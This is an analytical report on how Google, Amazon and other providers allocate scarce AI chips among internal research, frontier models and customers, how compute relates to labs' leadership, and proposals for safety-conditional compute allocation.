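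Some influence comes from outside this committee. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has no executive title, but one of the seven people Cai (2026) interviewed for the Reuters article *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* said he has used his standing to steer resources towards particular areas. One was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help. Google declined to answer questions about his role. If the source is right, a project's share of chips can depend on whether Brin likes it as well as on the committee's plan.

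### The researchers who went short

Bloomberg's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (May 2026) reports that several DeepMind researchers say they don't have plenty of chips, which might be surprising if DeepMind gets first access to Google's supply.

In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai noticed that Gemini couldn't tell from a photograph who was winning a board game. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, but concluded he would never get enough computing power for it at Google, and left to found a startup called Elorian. Dai also said that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, which led some people to abandon their work. He said Google still keeps a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but the pool shrinks when the company is training a large model.

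Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on both the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Gemini, had a different complaint. He thought Google was giving too little computing to post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its main training run. He and a colleague believed that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, would be the next big advance. They left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI. Reinforcement learning did become central to the leading models soon afterwards, so the work that goes short is not always the less valuable work. (Researchers whose neglected ideas came to nothing are less likely to tell a reporter about them.)

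Access to chips also affects what researchers choose to work on. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said the carrot for joining the main language-model effort was computing and promotion, and "the stick that you won't have any accelerators if you don't". According to Dai, researchers who want more computing now look for short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. A record of rejected requests, even if Google published one, would therefore understate the problem, because some researchers never ask.

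Anna Goldie's experience suggests that Google had more flexibility in allocating chips than these accounts imply. When she was about to leave to start a company, Google offered her more computing to stay. It had evidently found the chips or was prepared to take them from another project. She left and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million and, she said, now has about as much computing as Google had offered her.

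Not all startups are short of chips. Goldie's company, unlike the small firms in the FTC's documents, can pay in advance and buy from several suppliers. Dai said that a startup that pays for a year of computing gets it, whereas at Google the priorities might change. Among startups, the shortage seems to affect mainly those with little money.

These people all have something to gain from the story. Dai, Antonoglou and Goldie run young companies that need to recruit researchers, and promising them their own chips is a good way to do it. McGrath is chief scientist of another startup, and he left before the current shortage. But they gave their names and some details specific enough for Google to deny. Google replied to Bloomberg in general terms, saying that a "rigorous, ongoing process" directs computing to the most important priorities and balances customers' needs with long-term research.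 It did not dispute the 2024 pause in that statement.

### Tension between DeepMind and Cloud

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since co-founding it, would become its chair and that his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would take over. A week later, Cai reported that senior leaders in the cloud division expected the change to ease tensions with DeepMind over TPUs. Kavukcuoglu had already been DeepMind's main contact with the cloud division, and colleagues elsewhere in Google saw him as more interested in commercial products.

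The account of tension over TPUs comes from one anonymous source, who described what cloud leaders expected rather than any particular dispute. Still, the account suggests that cloud leaders thought DeepMind was getting too many TPUs, just as some researchers thought customers were. Both groups can be short of chips at once, so neither complaint shows which group had priority. If the cloud leaders hoped Kavukcuoglu would reverse the order of priority, Pichai's remarks in October gave them little reason to expect it.

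Two of Cai's sources said that limited computing and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for areas such as coding. The data on results can partly address whether this is why Gemini fell behind. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, left in the summer of 2026 because he was unhappy with his access to computing, according to The Information's reporting as relayed by 董. He had been a technical leader of Gemini, so the problem wasn't limited to people with side projects. The report does not make clear which work he wanted the chips for.

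### Whether the accounts conflict

Pichai says frontier research comes first, but researchers say they can't get chips. Most of the contradiction arises because the accounts concern different kinds of work.

| Source | Work that went short | What took priority |
|---|---|---|
| Pichai, October 2026 | Cloud sales that Google could have made | Frontier model development |
| Dai, on 2024 | Some research projects, for about a quarter | A large training run |
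| Antonoglou, up to 2024 | Post-training | Not specified |
| Researchers interviewed by Bloomberg | AI research, in their impression | Paying customers |
| Two sources of Cai | Coding and other parts of Gemini | Apparently other Gemini work |

Dai's account of 2024 supports Pichai's, because the projects that stopped lost their chips to a large training run, as one would expect if frontier models come first. The complaints about post-training and coding concern how chips are divided within the Gemini effort, so DeepMind can have priority for Google's computing and still leave one of Gemini's project leaders with too little.

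Pichai has agreed with part of the researchers' complaint. He said in October that some constraint is good for AI researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient methods, such as ones that use less memory. This shows that he doesn't claim to give every researcher what they want.

It is harder to tell whether exploratory research comes before paying customers. According to EconoTimes, Pichai said that DeepMind's research, as well as its frontier models, comes first. That conflicts with some employees' impression that customers come before them if "research" includes projects like Dai's, but not if he meant only research that feeds into the next Gemini.

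Pichai's promises to customers point to the second reading. He calls computing for the frontier non-negotiable and commitments to customers "sacrosanct". If Google has fewer chips than planned, it can keep both promises only by giving fewer chips to other uses. Suppose it expects 100 chips and assigns 40 to frontier models and 40 to signed contracts, leaving 20 for exploratory research, new customers and everyone else. If 10 chips arrive late, the total falls by 10 per cent, but the group without a guarantee loses half its chips.

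Google has also rented capacity from other companies, such as SpaceX, to serve large customers, according to StatementDog's summary of the July call. This costs more in the short term, but management expects it to pay off later. Paying extra to keep these customers supplied is better evidence of their standing with Google than how executives describe them.

Under the one-chip model, a provider's exploratory research should lose chips both to its flagship and to paying partners. Dai is a named witness to the loss to the flagship. There is also some support for the loss to paying partners. Bloomberg's interviewees had that impression, and Google's own engineers state that surges in cloud demand are one possible cause of clawbacks from its internal training market. But nobody has named a particular research project that stopped because Google gave its chips to a customer.

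The remaining disagreement is between Pichai, who says he thinks about what a project could be worth in five to ten years, and Dai, who describes researchers looking for whatever might improve the next Gemini. Both could be describing what they see. Pichai's examples, Waymo and quantum computing, are large enough to reach the chief executive. A researcher with an idea about board games first has to persuade several layers of managers, and a manager whose own results depend on the next Gemini has less reason to wait ten years.

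### Amazon: engineers make room for customers

Amazon employees' accounts describe pressure to put customers first. In May 2026, AWS executives told engineers to save as much computing as they could so that EC2, AWS's server-rental business, could meet all its customers' future needs, according to The Information's report as relayed by 董. AWS gave teams deadlines later in the year for reducing their use. Engineers began shutting down idle software-development servers so that AWS could rent them out.

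The instruction covered AI chips, but the details mostly concern CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. AI agents use a lot of these, for example to run software they have just written. One engineer who had been at AWS for several years said that getting a CPU server now took days instead of hours, and that this might delay projects. AWS replied that it could still meet the great majority of internal and external computing needs, and that working with its teams to use EC2 efficiently was not new.

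Customers with contracts seem to have noticed little of the shortage. A consultant who helps companies use AWS had not seen shortages of the CPU capacity those companies had reserved, but spot capacity had become harder to get in large quantities. As at Google, users without guaranteed capacity felt the shortage first, whether or not they worked for the company.

Amazon loses almost nothing by turning off an idle development server, so doing so makes sense whatever the company's priorities are, and it doesn't show that Amazon puts customers ahead of its own AI research. For frontier labs, the comparison that matters is between Anthropic and the Amazon teams that develop the Nova models, and an engineer's wait for a CPU is little evidence of how Amazon divides chips between them.

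There are only indirect clues about that comparison. Amazon committed a huge cluster of Trainium chips to Anthropic even though Anthropic competes with Amazon's own model developers. In December 2025, Andy Jassy put the Nova teams and Amazon's chip designers under one executive, Peter DeSantis, which could help Nova's developers get chips suited to their models, and perhaps get them early. Under the one-chip model, Amazon would favour Anthropic as long as Claude earns more per chip than Nova does. If Nova caught up, Amazon could favour Nova instead, at least for chips it had not already promised to Anthropic.

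## Data on results: does more capacity make a lab lead?

Getting chips first matters only if extra chips lead to better models or more customers, and they don't do so reliably. In 2026 Anthropic took the lead after starting the year with roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's computing, while Google, which owns more AI chips than any other company, fell behind.

### What counts as leading

Independent rankings compare models on the same tests. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis (Dias, 2026, *Nothing is on Fire at Google*). It scored four points above Claude Opus 4.6 and cost less than half as much to run. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second. Such rankings leave out any stronger models that labs have not released.

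Revenue shows what customers will pay for. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. But the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing AI companies use. Before 2026 OpenAI counted only 20 per cent of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, and since April it has received no share of them. Cloud sales made up 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from serving models in 2025. Subtracting 25 per cent from its second-quarter figure for 2026 leaves $8.7 billion, so Anthropic was probably still ahead. Google's own models were earning about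 $3 billion a quarter, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Tencent News summarised in August.

The speed of a lab's internal research might predict next year's rankings better than either measure, but outsiders can barely see it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, but their research may not be speeding up nearly as fast.

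### From chips to better models

The most direct way to use extra chips is to train a bigger model or train on more data. The computing used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research computing on experiments rather than final training runs, and that other labs show the same pattern. A lab with more chips can test more ideas before committing to a large run and find out sooner which ones fail.

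Serving models to users brings in the money for the next round of chips. A lab without enough serving capacity has to turn away paying users, however good its model is. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini in June 2026 because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens.

OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Suppose a leading lab has 100 units of computing and uses 50 to serve users, 40 for experiments and 10 to train its next big model. A lab with 50 units can also use 10 for training, but it then has 40 left for experiments and users, compared with the leader's 90. A smaller lab can therefore produce an equally large model, at least for a while, by testing fewer ideas or serving fewer people.

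### How far behind half the chips would leave a lab

Because the computing used for frontier training grows so fast, a shortage of chips can be expressed as a delay. If the leader has r times as much computing as another lab, and frontier training computing grows g-fold each year, the other lab is

ln r / ln g

years behind. Epoch's November 2026 figure for g is 5. A lab held to half the leader's computing is therefore ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years behind, or a little over five months. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the same shortage would leave the lab seven and a half months behind, because the leader would have taken longer to double its computing.

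The calculation assumes that each lab's largest training run is proportional to its total computing, that both labs use their chips equally well, and that the leader stays on the trend. It also ignores how long the runs last. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, so the yearly growth from using more or faster chips is closer to 3.6-fold. At that rate, a lab with half the chips would be about six and a half months behind. The smaller lab could also run its chips for twice as long, although Epoch thinks runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile.

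A lab that is five months behind in computing may not be five months behind in capability. Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, has been rising by about 14 points a year at the frontier, so five months corresponds to about six points. Some of that gain came from better training methods, which a lab with half the chips can also use, so it may trail by less than six points. But a lab that runs fewer experiments finds fewer improvements of its own, and this could widen the gap over several years.

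The table applies the formula to Epoch's estimates for December 2025, which are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines this unit by comparing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak speed doesn't account for memory or networking, so two fleets with the same total may do different amounts of useful work.

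| Lab | Median estimate | 90 per cent range | Implied delay behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 0.7 months |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.8 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.2 months |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 7.8 months |

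If computing capacity alone decided which lab led, OpenAI would have been ahead in early 2026, with DeepMind just behind. But the estimates are very uncertain. With OpenAI at its median estimate, DeepMind's range runs from four months behind to almost three months ahead. The totals also include computing used to serve models to customers, while Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. OpenAI had 46 per cent more computing than Anthropic overall, but if research took 60 per cent of Anthropic's chips and half of OpenAI's, OpenAI had only 22 per cent more for research.

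### Google: plenty of chips and a bad year

Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that 3.4 million of them were installed and running, and that DeepMind's research and models used 46 per cent of those. The 46 per cent figure involves a lot of guesswork. Google has said that its cloud business uses about half of its machine-learning computing. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models account for about 35 per cent of that half, because businesses use Gemini through the cloud, and that DeepMind uses 57 per cent of the other half. Epoch chose 57 per cent partly because Google has treated frontier AI as a high priority, so the estimate can't be used as evidence of that priority.

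Epoch AI also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepMind's training and research alone took about 40 per cent of Google's computing. That share of Google's 3.4 million is roughly 1.4 million, compared with about 0.9 million for OpenAI's research. If both estimates are right, DeepMind went into 2026 with about one and a half times as much computing for research as OpenAI. It then missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Fortune (2026), and still hadn't released the model by late September.

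Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the cause was a failure to prioritise coding. Two of the seven people Cai interviewed blamed both limited computing and disputes between project leaders. Four blamed bureaucracy for slow releases, according to CTech's version of the story. Google also tried changing its training data to improve Gemini's coding, but the results were disappointing, and Cloud, DeepMind and Android each built their own coding tools (The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*). The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) adds that decisions were harder because the leading researchers were split between London and California.

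More chips might well have helped the coding teams, but if DeepMind had as much research computing as Epoch's evidence suggests, its leaders could have taken those chips from other projects. In that case, the teams' shortage looks more like a result of DeepMind's own priorities than of how much Google gave DeepMind. This conclusion would be weaker if DeepMind's true total was near the bottom of Epoch's range.

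SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on Google's allocation. It argues that Google sold computing capacity to Anthropic, Gemini's direct competitor, on long contracts with no plan to get it back. Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, rent out spare capacity on terms that let them reclaim it for their own researchers. SemiAnalysis expects more than 20 per cent of the TPUs that Google ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 to go directly to Anthropic.

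Those shipments cannot have caused a slump that began in the spring of 2026. Google was already renting Anthropic hundreds of thousands of TPUs, which may have contributed, but the new shipments will mostly affect models trained in 2027. SemiAnalysis said in August that Google had practically no chance of regaining the lead. Use surged after Google released Gemini 4 Argon that autumn, which suggests that the company could still compete.

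### Anthropic: first place on rented chips

Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, and estimates of how many it had at the end of 2025 conflict. Epoch's estimate starts from an internal memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity against OpenAI's 1.9. Cloud spending suggests a larger gap, since Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion that year, only 42 per cent of what OpenAI spent. The formula puts Anthropic nearly three months behind OpenAI using Epoch's estimate and six and a half months behind using spending. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain some of the difference between the two estimates.

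Anthropic had less computing capacity than OpenAI and still pulled ahead. Cai describes it as moving ahead in April 2026 with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. Quartz (2026) reports that by then Anthropic had 40 per cent of American companies' spending on AI, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 50 to 27 per cent. Anthropic signed its multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google that same month, too late for the new capacity to have trained the model.

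Earlier decisions by Anthropic's suppliers did matter. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, or 40 per cent of Epoch's estimate for the lab. If Amazon had kept those chips and Anthropic had found no replacement, the formula would put Anthropic almost four months further back. Google's lead in early 2026 lasted only a few weeks, according to Dias, so four months could easily have decided which lab was in front. A lab can probably overcome a moderate disadvantage in chips through better research, but Anthropic's success doesn't show that it could have succeeded without a large allocation.

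### Chinese labs

Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than American ones, and China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch. Yet in October 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. It was the strongest open-weight model on that index (one that anyone can download and run).

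By the same formula, a delay of six and a half months corresponds to the leader having 2.4 times as much computing. Epoch's comparison doesn't cover Chinese labs, but Z.ai's disadvantage in computing is probably much greater. If it had a tenth of the leader's computing, the formula would predict a delay of about 17 months.

One likely reason is that catching up takes less computing power than leading, because a follower can learn from published research and released models and doesn't have to repeat all the leader's failed experiments. Chips may therefore matter more for holding first place than for staying within a year of it. However, the comparison covers only one ability, and Z.ai may be further behind in others.

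### Labs with their own data centres

A lab that belongs to a company with its own data centres still has to compete for chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Roughly half of the capacity in operation (between a third and four-fifths) went to Meta's frontier lab, and most of the rest ran the systems that select posts and advertisements for users. Those systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so Meta's executives, much like Google's, have to divide chips between the lab and the existing business. Meta also signed large contracts to rent computing from other companies, and by June 2026 it was using so much Gemini that Google limited its use.

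Until SpaceX bought xAI, it was the only independent AI developer that owned most of the computing it used, according to Epoch AI. It had the least computing of the five American labs at the end of 2025, so a shortage of chips could explain why it trailed up to then. Since then, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, has become the largest known AI data centre, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

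SpaceXAI owns the Colossus data centres and could have used all of their chips to develop its Grok models. Instead, it rented Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. This fits the one-chip model, in which an owner rents chips to a competitor when the rent is worth more than the owner's own next project.

### Success also buys chips

Comparing labs' chips with their rankings at the end of 2026 would probably exaggerate how much chips matter, because labs with popular models can afford more of them. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on computing then doubled from about $3 billion that quarter to a reported $6 billion in the second (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)), and reached nearly $10 billion in the third. The revenue growth came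 before the increase in spending, although Anthropic earned that revenue with models trained on earlier chips.

Investors respond to success too. In April, OpenAI's heavy spending on computing was making its shares harder to sell, while Anthropic had a reputation for discipline, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue still tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August.

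The effect of talent is harder to separate from the effect of chips. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic (Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026)). Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over Google's agreement with the Pentagon, a reason unrelated to chips. But Shazeer reportedly left because he couldn't get enough computing power. If so, Google's allocation damaged Gemini partly by driving him away, and comparing only labs with equally good researchers would miss that damage.

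Labs can also make up for one provider's refusal by buying from another. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest served other AI developers, recommendation systems and many other uses, so a rich lab could outbid some of those users when their contracts ended. GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026, partly because the labs were outbidding other users.

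The option of outbidding other users may not last. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI computing and quadruple their own each year, while the total triples. Their share reaches 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent in five. By then few other users would be left to outbid, so a provider's refusal would harm a lab much more than it does now.

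### What would show cause and effect

The best evidence would come from a lab that lost access to chips for a reason unrelated to its prospects. If a storm or an electrical fault delayed a data centre, researchers could compare the lab's progress before and after with that of similar labs whose data centres opened on time. They would need to know how much capacity the lab had expected, whether it found a replacement, and which models it would have trained there.

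Even then, the effect could be hard to see. Suppose a lab expects 1.5 million H100-equivalents but has only 1.2 million until a late building opens. By the formula, it would be 1.7 months behind, or about two points on Epoch's capabilities index. Labs often release flagship models several months apart, so one delay of this size could be hard to distinguish from normal variation in release timing. To detect an effect, researchers would need either a much larger loss or records of many delays. CoreWeave has disclosed late deliveries but hasn't said which lab was waiting.

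From early 2027, SpaceXAI can end its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, which would be a large and sudden loss of chips for Anthropic. That loss would still be a poor test of whether capacity makes a lab lead, because SpaceXAI might give notice just when Claude was taking customers from Grok. The effects of losing the chips would then be hard to separate from changes already happening in the market.

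Google may already have better data, because it takes chips back from flexible training jobs unpredictably. The company could compare teams that lost chips with similar teams that happened to keep theirs, counting the experiments each finished and the improvements that reached the next Gemini. That would measure how much chips help research inside one lab. To learn whether chips decide which lab leads, researchers would also need to know how rivals responded.

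## Precedents and arguments: could providers favour safer developers, and should they?

A lab with half the leader's chips is about five months behind by the delay formula, and in 2026 the leading lab has sometimes changed within weeks. Labs therefore have good reason to accept their suppliers' conditions, which could include safety practices as well as payment. Under safety-conditional allocation, a cloud provider would give more or earlier capacity to developers whose safety practices it considers stronger. None of the three large cloud providers has announced such a policy. But providers have cut customers off over their conduct, and the owner of one supplier said in 2026 that the supplier could take back a frontier lab's chips if the lab's AI harmed humanity.

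### From public policy to private contracts

The idea that providers could favour safer developers comes largely from two papers published in early 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, computing is easy to measure, few companies make the equipment, and suppliers can withhold it. Among other uses, the paper suggests steering chips towards projects that reduce risk. It acknowledges that many economists would rather give people money than goods. But in a shortage, a safety researcher with a grant still has to outbid much richer buyers.

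The boldest proposal from Sastry and colleagues is a "compute reserve", in which a government would buy most of the newest chips at market price and release them at a pace it considered safe. Every six months it might review the evidence and, if AI was advancing too quickly, fill only half of each order and hold the rest until the next review. They acknowledge that the reserve would need a great deal of money up front, push up chip prices, hold stock that loses value and give a few officials power over a whole technical field. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which of its proposals, if any, would be desirable.

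Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers take on a role like that of banks under anti-money-laundering rules. Providers would check who their customers are, keep records, look for suspicious activity and refuse service to those who break the rules. The plan built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But Heim and colleagues also suggest that a provider could add safety requirements to its own terms of service and enforce them without government action.

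### Four ways to write safety into a contract

The simplest design is a minimum standard, with safety practices as a condition of delivery in the contract. Before handing over a cluster above a certain size, the provider would require the lab to show, for example, that it has a published safety policy and that an outside tester has examined its latest model. The lab would promise to maintain these practices, and the contract would state what happens if it stops. Heim and colleagues list responses milder than a complete cut-off, including slower access, limits on particular jobs, a smaller allocation and a fine.

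The provider could check part of this itself. Cloud companies can probably tell from data they already hold whether a customer is running a large training job or serving users, and how much computing the job has used. But as of 2024, they would have needed to see a customer's code or data to tell whether it had run a particular safety test. For safety tests, the clause would therefore have to rely on documents from the lab or on an outside assessor.

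A lab's place in the queue would depend on its contract's rule for shortages. Suppose three labs have ordered 40,000, 40,000 and 20,000 accelerators, and only 80,000 arrive. If the labs share the shortfall in proportion to their orders, each gets 80 per cent of what it ordered. If the provider has promised one of the larger labs full delivery because of its safety record, that lab gets all 40,000 and the other two get two-thirds of their orders. The provider still rents out every chip, so the promise costs it little. But it has to rank its customers on safety, which is harder than checking that each one meets a minimum standard.

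A price discount could take the form of a rebate that the provider pays once an assessor has confirmed the lab's practices. Providers already charge labs very different prices, so the mechanism would be familiar. The effect is less predictable. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model labs that race to build a powerful system and divide the computing they buy between performance and safety. If S is the computing a lab spends on safety and P the computing it spends on performance, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

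A × S^α / p^θ, where p = B × P^β

Here p is the system's performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A and B reflect how productive the lab is at each kind of work. α and β measure how much each kind benefits from extra computing. If a discount lets the lab multiply S and P by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, and θ at 1.5, doubling both kinds of computing multiplies the odds by 0.84. A lab's chance of avoiding disaster would then fall from 90 per cent to 88 per cent.

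A lab with cheaper chips might also change how it divides them, so Jensen and colleagues calculate how competing labs would respond to one another. A large enough discount for a single lab can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. Helping a lab that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces the risk too, but helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. If today's leading labs differ only modestly in their caution, a small discount for the most cautious could do harm, while a provider that offered a discount large enough to work would largely be choosing which lab wins the race.

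A provider could reserve capacity for safety researchers outside the labs, under separate contracts with universities or testing organisations. It would have to judge research projects but not rate competing labs. Amazon already supports academic research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) through awards and university centres. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Amazon's safety framework in which the company names these programmes but doesn't promise them any quantity of chips.

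A supply contract could also require a lab to spend a fixed share of its chips on safety, taken from its other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking them from paying customers with taking them from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. At the start of Gan's scenario, capability research uses 50 per cent of a lab's computing, customers 45 and safety research 5. Taking chips from customers reduces their service now but leaves the development schedule unchanged. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before stronger models arrive, but customers wait longer for those models and for the chips freed when development ends.

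Whether a lab loses less by taking computing from capability research or from customer service depends partly on how much research already uses. In Gan's model, taking it from research becomes the smaller loss once research's share passes about 64 per cent. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At such a lab, a safety clause would probably slow research before it reduced service.

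Gan also finds that safety research should get more of its computing early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. In the baseline scenario, moving chips from customers to safety work in this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption, so the result shows how the model behaves and is not a forecast. A more useful finding for someone drafting a contract is that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, unless that research also makes models more capable.

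### Parler, Unit 8200 and acceptable-use terms

In January 2021, days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. AWS said that Parler had broken its terms by failing to remove posts that encouraged violence, and that it had sent the company 98 examples over several weeks. AWS gave Parler about a day's notice. Parler sued, arguing that it was entitled to 30 days to correct a breach and that Amazon was protecting Twitter, a Parler competitor that had recently signed a large contract with AWS. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about five weeks and then returned with a smaller hosting company.

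In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. Seven weeks earlier, the Guardian and two partner publications had reported that the unit was keeping a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had not looked at the unit's data, but that its own business records supported parts of the reporting.

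This fits Heim and colleagues' view that a provider can learn a lot about a customer without reading its files. But Microsoft found the evidence only after journalists told it where to look. A review it published that May had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 moved the data off Microsoft's servers soon after the first article and planned to use AWS.

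Both companies acted because of what the customer was doing with the service, which is what acceptable-use terms generally govern. AWS's policy forbids illegal activity, incitement to violence, material that exploits children, attacks on other computer systems, and spam. A lab that trains a powerful model without testing it for dangerous abilities breaks none of these rules. A provider could add a rule about testing, but a lab with a negotiated contract would have to agree to the change.

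The two cases are also weak precedents for rewarding good practice. Amazon and Microsoft withdrew services after public scandals, and neither offered better-behaved customers anything extra. Parler and Unit 8200 mainly needed hosting and storage, which many companies can supply. A frontier lab that lost a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would find it much harder to switch providers.

### Musk's right to reclaim Anthropic's chips

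The nearest thing to a safety condition on a frontier lab's chips comes from a post by Elon Musk. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The next morning, according to the blog Sensemaker, Musk wrote that his company reserved the right to take the computing back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". He had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), but he now wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was satisfied that Claude was "good for humanity".

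*Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the formal press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms the two companies later described to investors, which don't mention such a clause either. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

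From early 2027, Musk won't need a harm clause to end the contracts. He could end them because he thought Claude was dangerous, because he wanted the chips for Grok, or because another customer offered more, and the published terms wouldn't require him to say which.

Ending the contracts might be expensive. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. But SpaceX has told the regulator that it could easily find other users for the capacity because chips are so scarce. In a shortage, a supplier loses less money by dropping a customer, whether it acts on principle or on a whim. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, put the chance of the deal lasting two years at 80 per cent and thought the main uncertainty was Musk.

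Google has a similar arrangement with SpaceX. It pays $920 million a month for computing and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). Neither deal has a published term that lets the supplier reclaim chips specifically on safety grounds.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government came close to cutting Anthropic off from its suppliers in a dispute over safety limits the lab insisted on. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said he would label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it.

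Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from renting chips to Anthropic, because all three are military contractors. Anthropic argued that the law allowed a much narrower restriction, covering only the use of Claude in military contracts, and sued. The three cloud companies said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work. In April, Amazon and Google signed their multi-gigawatt expansions with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't appear to have lost any chips because of the dispute.

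A provider that rewarded labs for their safety practices could face the same kind of pressure. Anthropic regarded its limits as safeguards, but the Pentagon considered them a reason to exclude the company. A cloud company with large government contracts might hesitate to favour a lab for a policy the government dislikes.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to keeping humans in control of AI systems much more capable than people. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it was honouring this promise. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never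 received anything close to 20 per cent.

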